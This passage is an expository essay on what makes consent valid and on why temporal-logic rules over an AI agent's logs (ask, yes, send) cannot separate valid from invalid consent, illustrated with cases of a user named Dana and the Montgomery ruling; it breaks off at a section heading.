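# Valid consent and what consent signals leave out of an AI agent's specification

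## What consent does and how an agent records it

Consent is the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. It makes a surgeon's cut surgery rather than assault, and a neighbour's use of someone's car borrowing rather than theft. Most close dealings between people depend on consent. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) lists medical treatment, contact sports, haircuts and access to personal information as examples.

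An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as looking up orders and issuing refunds for people. Developers often instruct agents to act only after a person has agreed, so the agent needs a record of the agreement. The simplest record is a single true-or-false entry. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) criticizes computing for applying consent "in a purely uninterpreted manner", meaning that systems store the yes but cannot reason about what it means.

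### A power over other people's duties

Philosophers class consent as a normative power, meaning an ability to change rights and duties by choosing to do so. Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, explains it using legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme. Betty has a claim right that Alice not touch her, and Alice owes Betty the matching duty. If Betty consents, the duty lapses, and Alice no longer wrongs her by touching her. Promising is a related power, but it creates a duty instead of removing one. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared such powers to magic, because a nod is enough to remove a barrier to someone else's action.

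Consent removes one duty, owed to one person, so an act can still be wrong after that person consents to it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a traveller who borrows a friend's car to catch a flight. Because the friend consents, the traveller does not wrong the friend by taking the car. Taking it may still be wrong overall if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car that week. Renzo also points out that the power to consent serves both people. The consenter gains control over what others owe them, and the recipient, who may then act, gains a fair chance to avoid becoming a wrongdoer by mistake. The recipient's interest is a large part of the reason for keeping a record.

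### A yes and a valid yes

Suppose a software assistant is looking for health insurance for a woman called Dana. To get a quote, it has to send her health records to an insurer, so it asks whether she agrees, and Dana taps "yes". The tap is a consent signal, an observable act or record that others take as agreement, such as a signature or a spoken yes. The assistant logs the tap as "yes", and this entry is the consent proposition. Valid consent is more than a signal or a log entry, because it makes sending the records permissible when doing so would otherwise have wronged Dana.

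Five validity conditions separate the two. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, summarizes three of them as "informed, competent and free from duress", and Hurtig explains them in *Consent and Normativity*. To be informed, Dana must know the facts that bear on the sending, such as its purpose, likely benefits and risks. To be competent, she needs capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and express this particular decision at this particular time; serious intoxication or excruciating pain can take it away. For her consent to be uncoerced, it must not result from threats or manipulation. The act must also fall within the scope of her consent, meaning the acts, purposes, recipients and period it covers. Finally, she must not have withdrawn her consent by the time the records go out.

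Writers differ on what to call a yes that fails one of these tests. Ferzan prefers "assent". The philosopher John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, holds that invalid consent is no more consent than an invalid vote is a vote. Hurtig answers that an invalid argument is still an argument. The choice of word doesn't change what the assistant may do, because Dana's tap has not made the sending permissible on either usage.

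Hurtig goes further and doubts that valid consent ever changes anything. Suppose someone agrees to a facial tattoo that will be painful, expensive, permanent and ugly. If they do not see that the reasons count decisively against it, they are not sufficiently informed. If they see this and agree anyway, they are weak-willed, and so not competent. Valid consent would then exist only where the balance of reasons already favoured the act, so it could not change whether the act was permissible. This argument depends on a standard of competence that nobody meets for long, because people choose against their own better judgement every day without losing the authority to choose. It also treats permissibility as a sum of all reasons, whereas the claim about consent concerns a single duty owed to a single person. Hurtig still accepts the practical conclusion that institutions that require consent are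 among the best protections people have against each other's errors and limited altruism.

### What Dana has to do to consent

Suppose Dana meets the conditions of information, competence and freedom. There are three main views on what she must then do to consent, and each gives the tap a different role.

On the mental-state account, consent requires no outward act. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is the state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that signifying it only supplies evidence. Ferzan calls consent "willed acquiescence", the inner decision that this is okay with me. If she sees a neighbour cutting across her lawn and decides that it is okay with her, the neighbour does her no wrong, even if she says nothing. She argues from autonomy that if the power to consent exists so that people can govern their own boundaries, choosing should be enough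 to exercise it, just as an owner can abandon a bicycle by deciding to leave it unclaimed. On this account, Dana's tap is evidence of consent, but it could be misleading because she might have been aiming for the button next to it.

Other people cannot see a waiver. Jorgensen Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, stresses that consent also changes what bystanders should do. If someone walks off with a colleague's mug, the others have a reason to help get it back, unless the colleague agreed to lend it. Consent can coordinate people this way only if they can tell whether someone has given it. If consent is a wholly private act, the recipient faces a moral risk and has no reliable way to reduce it.

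Kleinig takes the opposite view. On his communicative account, consent is a gesture, word or other recordable behaviour that conveys permission, and the moral position of the two parties does not change until one has communicated permission to the other. Dana's tap is therefore the consent itself. This is the most convenient theory for anyone building an agent, because the software can log the consent directly.

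The main difficulty for this view is consent that has not been communicated. Hurtig describes a host who writes on Monday that a friend is welcome to stay, in a letter that reaches the friend on Wednesday. It seems plain that the host consented on Monday. Hurtig also describes a paralysed patient who agrees to an operation but cannot say so, and a research volunteer whose completed form is lost in transit. Renzo points out that if consent requires the other side to understand it, a spam filter can prevent someone from consenting by email. One repair, which Renzo attributes to Victor Tadros, is to require only an attempt to communicate. This resolves the cases of the letter and the lost form but does little for the patient, who cannot make the attempt.

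Ferzan also objects that if certain words by themselves constitute consent, a claim that someone consented cannot be false once they are spoken, whatever the speaker meant. She cites the old legal doctrine that a wife, by saying "I do", consents to sex throughout the marriage. She argues that most people reject this doctrine because it is false, but that if consent were purely a matter of convention, no fact could make it false.

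The third account requires both an inner state and an outward act. Jorgensen Bolinger counts Dougherty among its defenders. Dougherty holds that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, also denies that a mental act is enough, but accepts many kinds of behaviour besides speech. On the third account, Dana's tap would be only half of her consent. But intentions can differ from behaviour, as Jorgensen Bolinger notes, so a view adopted partly to make consent observable leaves a necessary part of it hidden. She argues instead that communicative behaviour is ordinarily sufficient and that the intention to consent is not strictly necessary.

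This debate seems unlikely to end soon. Renzo observes that people's intuitions about the test cases conflict, and that each side's analogy assumes its answer. Those who model consent on promising see it as public, while those who model it on abandonment see it as private. He proposes that full consent requires both the right mental state in the consenter and a recipient who is sensitive to that state. If the recipient isn't sensitive to it, the consent is defective and something is still owed, perhaps an apology or an explanation. An assistant that responds to one stored entry, and would respond the same way whatever Dana had in mind, seems unlikely to have that kind of sensitivity.

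An engineer can proceed without knowing which account is right, though. On the mental-state account, the assistant has to infer from the tap that there was a waiver, and then infer that the waiver is valid. On the communicative account, the tap is itself the waiver, so the assistant only has to infer its validity. Even this account, which gives the signal the most weight, leaves all five validity conditions to check.

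### Wronging someone and being to blame for it

Alexander's account depends on distinguishing whether an act wrongs someone from whether the person who did it is to blame. Ferzan gives examples of wrongdoing without blame and blame without wrongdoing. A driver who runs someone over by pure accident has done wrong without being culpable. If a gunman shoots at a man to kill him and finds that he was already dead, the gunman has killed nobody but is still culpable.

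The distinction lets the mental-state theorist explain why signals of consent seem so important. On this view, a signal affects whether someone is to blame, because it settles what they could reasonably believe. Jorgensen Bolinger gives the example of borrowing a mug. If the owner has silently agreed to lend it, a borrower who takes it acts permissibly but is to blame for taking it without good reason to believe the owner agreed. If the owner says yes without inwardly agreeing, the borrower is not permitted to take the mug but is not to blame for taking it.

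Alexander, Hurd and Peter Westen have turned the same distinction against Dougherty. They compare two cases. In one, two shy people each want to have sex and correctly believe that the other does, but neither says so. In the other, a man proceeds while knowing that his partner is unwilling. If consent requires communication, both encounters lack it, and everyone involved knows this. Dougherty would then seem to have to call the shy lover and the assailant equally culpable. He replies that permissibility is a yes-or-no matter while badness comes in degrees, and that sex against someone's will is far worse than sex without an expressed agreement. This reply seems right, so the culpability argument cannot settle which account of consent is true.

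If Dana complains, the people who run the assistant can point to its check for a recorded yes. That check bears on whether they are to blame, but she can still have been wronged, and protecting her from that was presumably the reason for asking her.

### Propositions, traces and the rule

To state "act only after consent" so that a computer can check it, developers need a way to describe a course of events. They start from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. Three are enough here: *ask* (the assistant shows the prompt), *yes* (Dana's agreement is recorded) and *send* (the records go out). A trace is the sequence of sets of propositions that are true at each step. If the assistant asks, Dana agrees and the assistant sends, the trace is

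⟨{ask}, {yes}, {send}⟩.

Anything for which the developer has defined no proposition is absent from the trace.

Temporal logic adds operators that range over the steps. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced its linear form in 1977 for checking programs. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, teach it through a browser game in which a spell works only when a formula is true of the trace the player has built so far. Two operators do the work for consent. G, "globally", means that what follows holds at this step and at every later one. O, "once", means that what follows has held at least once up to now. With an arrow for "if … then", the consent rule is

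G(send → O yes),

or in words: whenever the records are sent, a yes came earlier. Written out in full, for every step *i* at which *send* is true there must be a step *j* ≤ *i* at which *yes* is true.

On the trace above, *send* is false at the first two steps, so the condition holds there trivially. At the third step, *send* is true and *yes* was true one step earlier, so the rule is satisfied. If the last two steps are swapped, giving ⟨{ask}, {send}, {yes}⟩, the rule fails at the second step, and a later *yes* doesn't change that. If Dana never answers and the assistant sends nothing, the rule holds because it only restricts sending. If she agrees once and the assistant sends the file forty times over the next ten years, the rule holds every time.

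Bisping and colleagues define "once" (O) to include the present step, so a yes and a sending at the same instant would pass. To require an earlier yes, one can add the operator Y, "yesterday", which appears beside O in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), and write G(send → Y O yes). When each step holds a single event, as here, the two versions agree.

Rules of this kind are in use for current agents. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a retail assistant that must identify a customer before it opens an order. Their system records the inputs, outputs and stored data of each tool call (a request from the model for other software to do something) and blocks any call that would break the rule. In their tests, leading commercial models followed the rules about 81 per cent of the time on average without safeguards,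 and every time with the system.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy that requires approval first. It builds traces from a fixed vocabulary of checkable tests, one of which is true when text entering the model matches a given pattern. A developer could define *yes* as such a match on Dana's reply. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses such rules to train a model, rewarding it according to the weighted share of rules that its trace satisfies. Its propositions describe observable properties of tool calls, namely which call happened, in what order, with what arguments and with what result. These systems can guarantee that *send* never comes before *yes*, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the test that makes *yes* true.

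### Five Danas

In each of the following versions, the assistant asks, Dana taps yes, and the assistant sends her records. The log is the same each time and satisfies the rule, but one validity condition fails in each version.

- The prompt mentions the quote and omits that the insurer will keep the file afterwards. Dana would have wanted to know, and her consent is uninformed.
- Dana is still under sedation after a hospital procedure when the prompt appears. She can tap a button. She cannot weigh the decision, so she lacks capacity.
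- Her employer has threatened her with consequences if she does not agree. She understands the prompt perfectly well and taps yes out of fear, which makes the consent coerced.
- The same transmission that carries the file to the insurer also carries it to a partner firm that the prompt never named. Dana agreed to one recipient, and the second is outside the scope of her consent.
- Between the tap and the sending, Dana telephones the company's help line and withdraws. The clerk writes this down in a call log that the assistant does not read.

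Blame falls differently across these cases. Whoever wrote the misleading prompt is an obvious candidate for it, but the developer and the insurer may have had no reason to suspect the employer's threat. The phone call raises a different difficulty, because the company had been told that Dana changed her mind and its assistant had not. Dana told someone who understood her, so she has withdrawn consent on any of the three accounts. If she had changed her mind and told no one, the accounts would disagree again. For Ferzan, the permission would presumably have ended when she changed her mind, while a follower of Kleinig would probably say that it lasted until she picked up the phone.

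## Why identical traces can hide different consents

The log is the same whether Dana is alert or sedated. No rule over the same propositions can therefore distinguish the two cases, even if it uses more operators or requires a stricter order of events.

### Two histories with one trace

A history is a complete course of events, including all the facts that nobody wrote down. A trace retains far less. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gets from one to the other with a labelling function, which assigns to each state of a system the set of propositions that are true in it. Applying it to every state of a history in turn gives the trace. If the only propositions are *ask*, *yes* and *send*, two versions of Dana's story come out like this:

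| Step | Alert Dana | Sedated Dana | Label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt appears while she is wide awake | The prompt appears while she is under sedation | {ask} |
| 2 | She weighs the request and taps yes | She taps yes, unable to weigh it | {yes} |
| 3 | The assistant sends her records | The assistant sends her records | {send} |

Alert Dana: ⟨{ask}, {yes}, {send}⟩

Sedated Dana: ⟨{ask}, {yes}, {send}⟩

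Suppose the alert Dana also meets the other validity conditions, so her consent is valid and the sedated Dana's is not. The developer could require two taps before the agent sends anything, with the rule G(send → O(yes ∧ Y O yes)). Each Dana tapped once, so this rule blocks sending in both cases. If each had tapped twice, the rule would allow it in both.

### The proof

Write *t*(*i*) for the set of propositions at step *i* of a trace *t*. Finkbeiner gives the conditions under which a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true at step *i*:

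- A proposition *a* is true at *i* if it belongs to *t*(*i*).
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at *i* if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true if both parts are.
- X φ ("next") is true at *i* if φ is true at *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at *i* if ψ is true at some step *k* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every step from *i* up to *k* − 1.

The backward-looking operators work the same way, with O covering the steps up to *i* and Y covering only the step just before it. G needs no separate condition because we can define it from U and ¬. Finkbeiner's traces never end, so Dana's log continues with empty sets after the sending.

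**Claim.** If two histories have the same trace, every formula has the same truth value in both, at every step.

**Proof.** The argument is by induction on the length of the formula. The shortest formulas are single propositions. Whether *a* is true at step *i* depends only on the set at step *i*, and the two histories have the same set there. Now take a longer formula and assume that the claim holds for all shorter ones. If the formula is ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ, its value at *i* depends on the values of its parts at *i*, and the histories agree on those. If it begins with X or Y, its value depends on a shorter formula at a neighbouring step. If it is built with U or O, its value depends on shorter formulas at a range of steps. The histories agree at each of these steps as well. There is no other way to build a formula, so the claim holds for all of them. ∎

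Suppose a formula defined valid consent, meaning it was true in exactly the histories where the consent is valid. It would be true for the alert Dana and false for the sedated one. Their traces are the same, so this contradicts the claim, and no such formula exists.

The same argument applies to any function of the trace, not only to formulas in temporal logic. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, treat an LTL objective as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each course of events. A neural network that takes only the log as input must also give both Danas the same score, and so must a trace-based reward like AgentLTL's.

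This sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that 1,000 people leave this trace and that 30 of them lacked capacity. A rule based on the trace either sends all 1,000 files, 30 of them wrongly, or sends none, including those of the 970 people who validly agreed. If a share *p* of the people with a given trace gave invalid consent, every such rule errs in at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* of the cases, and choosing at random cannot lower that minimum. To guarantee that no file is sent without valid consent, a developer would have to forbid sending altogether, because any trace that contains *send* could have come from a sedated Dana.

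### A fact that nobody recorded

The claim holds for a fixed vocabulary, and the developer can change the vocabulary. With a new proposition *sedated*, the sedated Dana's trace becomes

⟨{ask, sedated}, {yes, sedated}, {send, sedated}⟩

while the alert Dana's stays as it was. The rule G(send → O(yes ∧ ¬sedated)) is now true of the alert Dana's trace and false of the other.

Subramani and colleagues take this approach to its limit. Their propositions are all the possible transitions of a system, each a combination of a state, an action and the next state, so histories that differ in any state or action have different traces. This is feasible in a small simulated world. A developer working with real people has to choose a short list of propositions, and Huang and van der Meyden (2014) point out in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* that a fixed set of propositions cannot distinguish an arbitrarily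 large set of states. Three propositions allow only eight different labels per step. Dana could be feverish, newly bereaved or in great pain, and a formula can include any of these conditions only if a proposition covers it, alone or together with others.

A condition is expressible over a vocabulary if some formula is true in exactly the histories where it holds. It is observable if the assistant, or someone who reports to it, can find out in time whether it holds. Adding *sedated* to the vocabulary makes Dana's sedation expressible, but an assistant on her phone may have no way to detect it. Conversely, the software may register that she tapped yes a tenth of a second after the prompt appeared, too fast to have read it, but no formula over *ask*, *yes* and *send* can express the delay. Her phoned withdrawal is similar in that the clerk heard it, and a temporal formula can handle it once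 the call reaches the log.

### What refusing would have cost

Coercion is harder to capture because it depends on something that did not happen. Suppose the developer adds the propositions *no* (Dana declines) and *fired* (her employer fires her), and we compare two workplaces. Each fork is a choice Dana can make.

```
Workplace 1                       Workplace 2

ask --- yes --- send              ask --- yes --- send
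   \                                 \
    no --- (no penalty)               no --- fired
```

Dana taps yes in both workplaces, and both traces are ⟨{ask}, {yes}, {send}⟩. In Workplace 2 she agreed because she would have been fired for refusing. Since she agreed, her employer doesn't fire her, and *fired* is false throughout the actual history. The developer has the right proposition, but it is true only on the branch where Dana refuses. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that whether a trace satisfies an LTL property doesn't depend on any other trace.

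Recording threats would not capture all coercion. If the employer's threat came in an email, the developer could add a proposition *threat* to separate the two workplaces, and coercion would be one more fact that had gone unrecorded. But an email is a threat because of what it says about refusing, and an employer can coerce without sending one. If everyone in Dana's office remembers what happened to the last person who said no, her employer can coerce her without saying anything. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which models how AI systems help and harm people, includes implicit threats in its account of coercion. It also describes firms that control access to essential services and can use the prospect of a lockout to extract concessions over personal data.

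A branching-time logic evaluates formulas on the whole tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes a tree as a set of moments that can fork towards the future but never towards the past, so each moment has one past and possibly many futures. Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958. In the versions that computer scientists use, A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation". The developer can now write

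AG(send → O(ask ∧ EX(no ∧ AG ¬fired))).

Whenever the records go out, there was an earlier moment when the prompt appeared and Dana could have said no without anyone being fired afterwards. This is true in Workplace 1 and false in Workplace 2.

A tree shows which options are open at each point, and a list of all possible runs can leave this out. Imagine one employer who decides before the prompt appears whether to punish a refusal, and another who decides only after hearing it. Both workplaces allow the same three runs, in which Dana agrees, refuses safely, or refuses and loses her job. But only with the first employer is there ever a point at which Dana could refuse and be certain to keep her job. *A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) describes two equivalences between systems. Trace equivalence requires the same runs, and bisimulation also requires the same options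 at each point.

A similar indistinguishability result holds for branching-time logic. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a logic that includes LTL and the usual branching-time operators. If the developer deletes *fired* from the vocabulary, Workplaces 1 and 2 become bisimilar, so no CTL* formula can distinguish them.

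The rule also needs a model of how this employer would respond to a refusal. Almost any employer could fire someone for saying no, so if the tree contained every physical possibility, refusing would never be safe. Huang and van der Meyden make each agent's strategy, meaning its plan for choosing actions, part of the state of the system. A formula can then describe what follows a refusal if the employer keeps to his current plan.

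The model must also represent how bad each outcome is for Dana. Refusing has a drawback in Workplace 1 too, because she can't get a quote without her records. *Beneficent Intelligence* describes coercion as often involving a threat to make someone worse off than a baseline. Going without a quote leaves Dana where she was before the assistant asked, while losing her job leaves her much worse off. Moral accounts of coercion differ over where the baseline lies, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between them.

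Existing logics of influence supply parts of such a model. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) uses a logic of "seeing to it that", in which one agent influences another to do something by seeing to it that all of the other's rational choices lead to doing it. For example, two people share an apple, a banana and a pear, and the second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first eats the apple, the second's only rational choice is the banana, so the first has influenced the second to eat it. Threats and rewards can both influence someone in this way by changing the payoffs, so the definition doesn't single out coercion. The modeller must also stipulate which choices are rational for Dana, because the logic does not derive this from her preferences over outcomes, as Lorini and Sartor acknowledge.

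*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) defines coercion as one agent deliberately getting another to do something deliberately, and also deliberately making the other aware of this influence. A robber with a gun fits this definition, but a shop assistant who openly talks a customer into a purchase seems to fit it too, because the formula has no term for the consequences of refusing.

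Agents that learn from rewards face the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a task modal if success depends partly on what the agent could have done, such as always being *able* to return to its starting point. They prove that ordinary reward functions, which assign a number to each state and action, typically cannot express such tasks. "Dana could have refused safely" has the same form, but it concerns her options rather than the agent's.

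A developer can use a tree and a vocabulary for harms to express the condition that refusing was safe. Nobody can directly observe whether it was safe, because the refusal never happened. The assistant could at most infer it from evidence, such as how the employer treated people who did refuse.

### What Dana could tell apart

Suppose the employer is bluffing. Dana is in Workplace 1, but she taps yes out of fear because, for all she knows, she is in Workplace 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what can still happen from what may be true for all a person knows. The branches of a tree represent the first kind of possibility, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. To model Dana's knowledge, a developer has to compare her actual situation with others that would look the same to her.

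Huang and van der Meyden use the standard definition of knowledge. At each moment Dana has a local state, which contains all the information available to her. Dana knows that φ, written K φ, if φ is true at every moment of every possible history at which she has that same local state.

Knowledge in this sense depends on histories other than the actual one. Suppose the prompt displays a green padlock and the insurer will delete Dana's file after giving the quote. In one design, the padlock appears only for insurers that delete files, and in another it appears for every insurer. Exactly the same things could happen to Dana under both designs. Under the first, the insurer deletes the file in every situation that looks like this to her, so K *deletes* is true. Under the second, the insurer keeps the file in some situations that look the same to her, so K *deletes* is false.

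Finkbeiner uses the word "hyperproperties" for requirements that relate several runs to one another, and counts requirements about knowledge among them. HyperLTL, the subject of *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. If the padlock is the only thing on Dana's screen that varies, a developer could require

∀π ∀π′. G(lock_π ↔ lock_π′) → G(deletes_π ↔ deletes_π′).

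This formula is true when any two possible runs with the same padlock display also agree on whether the insurer deletes the file. The first design satisfies it and the second does not. Security engineers often use formulas of this family to keep a secret from an observer, but here the purpose is to make sure a fact reaches Dana. Finkbeiner reports that HyperLTL and the temporal logic of knowledge can each express things the other cannot, so HyperLTL cannot replace K in general.

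The alternatives are easier to check here than in the employer's case, because the developer decides when the padlock appears. Dana's local state is harder to establish, because the log can record everything on her screen but not how much of it she took in.

K is also limited because it makes Dana a perfect reasoner. Suppose that under clause 4 of the terms, the insurer shares files with a firm called Alder, and under clause 19, whatever Alder receives stays on record for ten years. Let φ be "Alder receives the file" and ψ be "the file stays on record for ten years". If Dana knows both φ and φ → ψ, both are true in every situation she cannot distinguish from the actual one. ψ is therefore true in all those situations too, which makes K ψ true. By this definition, Dana knows that the file stays on record for ten years even if she never connected the two clauses.

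The same argument works for any number of steps, so Dana knows every logical consequence of what she knows. She also knows every logical truth, even those too hard for anyone to work out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large number, and whom the standard definition therefore misrepresents. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka and includes a version in which anyone who knows a statement also knows every statement logically equivalent to it. A plain sentence and an equivalent string of double negatives would then inform Dana equally well, which is a poor result for a theory of informed consent. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) likewise concludes that the standard model credits people with far more knowledge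 than they can be expected to have.

In Halpern and Pucella's version, K also implies that if Dana doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it. But people who consent without knowing a relevant fact have often never thought about it.

K is still useful as a one-sided test. If a perfect reasoner could not work out from Dana's local state that the insurer keeps the file, Dana didn't know it either. A positive result is much weaker evidence that Dana did know.

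Halpern and Pucella review four repairs. The modeller can list the statements Dana knows, require that she be aware of a statement before she can know it, count as knowledge only what an algorithm representing her reasoning can confirm, or let her consider logically impossible situations possible. These repairs avoid the unrealistic inferences, and in its most permissive version each can represent Dana as knowing exactly the statements on any finite list. But they need more input, because someone must first find out what Dana knows.

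### What her words covered

In another of the five cases, Dana agreed to a prompt that named the insurer, but a partner firm also received the file. G(send → O yes) allows this partly because the proposition *send* covers every recipient and the formula doesn't tie a particular yes to a particular sending. The developer can define separate propositions for each recipient *r* and require G(send_r → O yes_r). The agent then can't send the file to the partner firm unless Dana has first said yes to that firm.

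But something has to convert Dana's single tap into truth values for *yes_insurer* and *yes_partner*. Suppose the prompt read "May we share your health records with Northway Insurance?", and the file went to a separate company that processes all of Northway's applications. The log contains every word of the exchange, Dana was alert, and she could have refused without penalty. It is still unclear whether "Northway Insurance" included the processor.

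The accounts of consent differ on how to settle this. On the mental-state account, the answer depends on what Dana had in mind, and she may never have thought about processors. On the communicative account, it depends on how people ordinarily understand such a sentence. Her tap would cover the processor in a town where people use an insurer's name for the whole chain of firms behind it, but the same tap on the same prompt would not in a town with stricter usage. The developer can observe the words and express a rule for each recipient, but still has to interpret the words to apply the rule. The same problem arises with the purpose of sending a file, since the same file can go to the same insurer for a quote or for marketing.

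### Adding a proposition called "valid_consent"

There is an easy way around the proof. The developer can add a proposition *valid_consent* and require

G(send → valid_consent),

so that the records go out only while a valid consent is in force. The two traces are no longer identical:

Alert Dana: ⟨{ask}, {yes, valid_consent}, {send, valid_consent}⟩

Sedated Dana: ⟨{ask}, {yes}, {send}⟩

The rule is true of the first trace and false of the second, and it would also separate the coerced and uninformed Danas from the others. Temporal logic can therefore express valid consent if its vocabulary already includes whether the consent is valid, but not if it has only *ask*, *yes* and *send*.

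The distinction between valid and invalid consent now depends on whatever determines when *valid_consent* is true. Finkbeiner's definition includes the labelling function in the model but doesn't specify how to compute it. The function labels each state separately, so it can label Workplaces 1 and 2 differently only if the state includes the employer's plan, as it does in Huang and van der Meyden's system. Something similar holds for what Dana knows.

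An assistant has to compute the label from evidence. If its code makes *valid_consent* true whenever Dana has tapped yes, the new rule permits sending in exactly the same cases as G(send → O yes). A better program might also use her hospital appointments, the time she spent on the prompt and recent messages from her employer. The indistinguishability argument still applies, because the program assigns the same label to any two histories that give it the same evidence, even if the consent is valid in only one of them. A human reviewer has the same limitation, though a nurse at Dana's bedside would have much better evidence about her sedation than the assistant does.

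The new proposition is still useful because it separates two questions that G(send → O yes) combines. The first is whether the software obeys the rule, which a model checker, a program that tests a system against a formula, can answer. The second is whether the label is right, which model checking cannot answer. Singh lists nine criteria for consent, among them free will, true beliefs, mental capacity and honesty on the part of the recipient. Only one of the nine, visibility, requires that consent be observable. A developer who replaces *valid_consent* with a separate proposition for each condition at least has to name the evidence for each. That evidence might be the wording of the prompt for information, a medical chart for capacity, and the employer's past conduct for freedom from coercion.

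## Whether the person was informed

The developer writes the prompt and the log can keep every word of it, so information seems the easiest of the five validity conditions to check. But the log contains much less about what Dana understood.

### From disclosure to decision

Suppose the insurer, Northway, will keep Dana's file for ten years. This fact informs her decision only if the assistant discloses it and she notices, understands, believes and uses it. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

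| Step | How it can fail for Dana | What a log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The prompt leaves out the ten years | The full text of the prompt |
| Notice | She scrolls past the sentence | Scrolling and time on screen |
| Understanding | She takes "file" to mean the application form, not her medical history | Her answer, if the assistant tests her |
| Belief | She assumes the law would forbid it | Her answer, if the assistant asks what she expects to happen |
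| Use | She never connects it with the diagnosis in her own records | Usually nothing |

Scrolling data can show that Dana did not read a sentence because it never appeared on her screen, but it cannot show that she read one that did appear. There is no record of whether she understood or believed the sentence unless someone asks her, and a correct answer may only repeat the wording of the prompt. The knowledge operator K does not model the steps of reading, understanding and believing, since it starts from the information Dana already has.

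The last step can fail even for someone who holds all the right beliefs. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people can know a robot has no feelings and still respond as if it did when it smiles, hesitates or holds their gaze. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it followed a script matched to their cultural background. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people about these effects would enable them to resist. They also report that people often react more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen, so the problem is probably milder for an assistant on Dana's phone.

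### How much the recipient must disclose

Nobody can disclose everything, so someone has to decide which facts Dana needs. Three standards are common. A professional standard requires disclosing what responsible practitioners customarily disclose. A reasonable-person standard requires disclosing what a reasonable person in the consenter's position would find significant, and an individual standard, what this particular consenter would. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced the professional standard with a combination of the other two.

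Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it. The obstetrician considered the risk of serious injury to the baby very small, and expected most women who were told about the problem to ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was deprived of oxygen and has cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have avoided his injuries.

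The Scottish courts applied the professional standard, and Montgomery lost because expert witnesses accepted the omission as proper practice. The courts made an exception for patients who ask about specific risks, but held that her repeated worries about the baby's size were too general to count. The UK Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask the question that would entitle them to an answer.

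The court accepted that the size of a risk is a medical question, but whether to take the risk is not, because that depends on what the patient values. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The second part of this test comes from Rogers v Whitaker, an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye for a patient who was already blind in the other.

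There are exceptions for emergencies, for patients who prefer not to know, and for information that would seriously damage the patient's health. The court accepted that its test would make lawsuits less predictable, but thought this tolerable because the test would protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

The professional standard would be the easiest of the three for a developer to program, as a checklist of what insurance brokers usually mention. The reasonable-person standard requires a judgment about people in Dana's position, and the court said that no percentage could settle what is material. The individual standard requires facts about Dana herself. If her former husband worked in Northway's claims department, for example, that would matter more to her than anything else in the prompt, though few customers care who works there. A doctor with ten minutes per patient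 would never learn this. An assistant that can search her messages may already have the information, so a test based on what the recipient should know could require more of the assistant than of the doctor.

*Montgomery* is a negligence case, though, so it concerns the recipient's conduct. In a separate judgment, Lady Hale quoted a textbook saying that the issue is whether the doctor disclosed enough to avoid negligence, not whether there was enough information to ensure consent. A doctor can take every reasonable care and the patient may still misunderstand. Under the ruling, a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information, "let alone by routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

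The court also had to decide what Montgomery would have chosen if she had known. The trial judge had rejected her evidence that she would have asked for a caesarean. The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion, largely because the obstetrician had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested one. Without the obstetrician's candid testimony, this question would have been much harder to answer.

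### Lies about a deal-breaker

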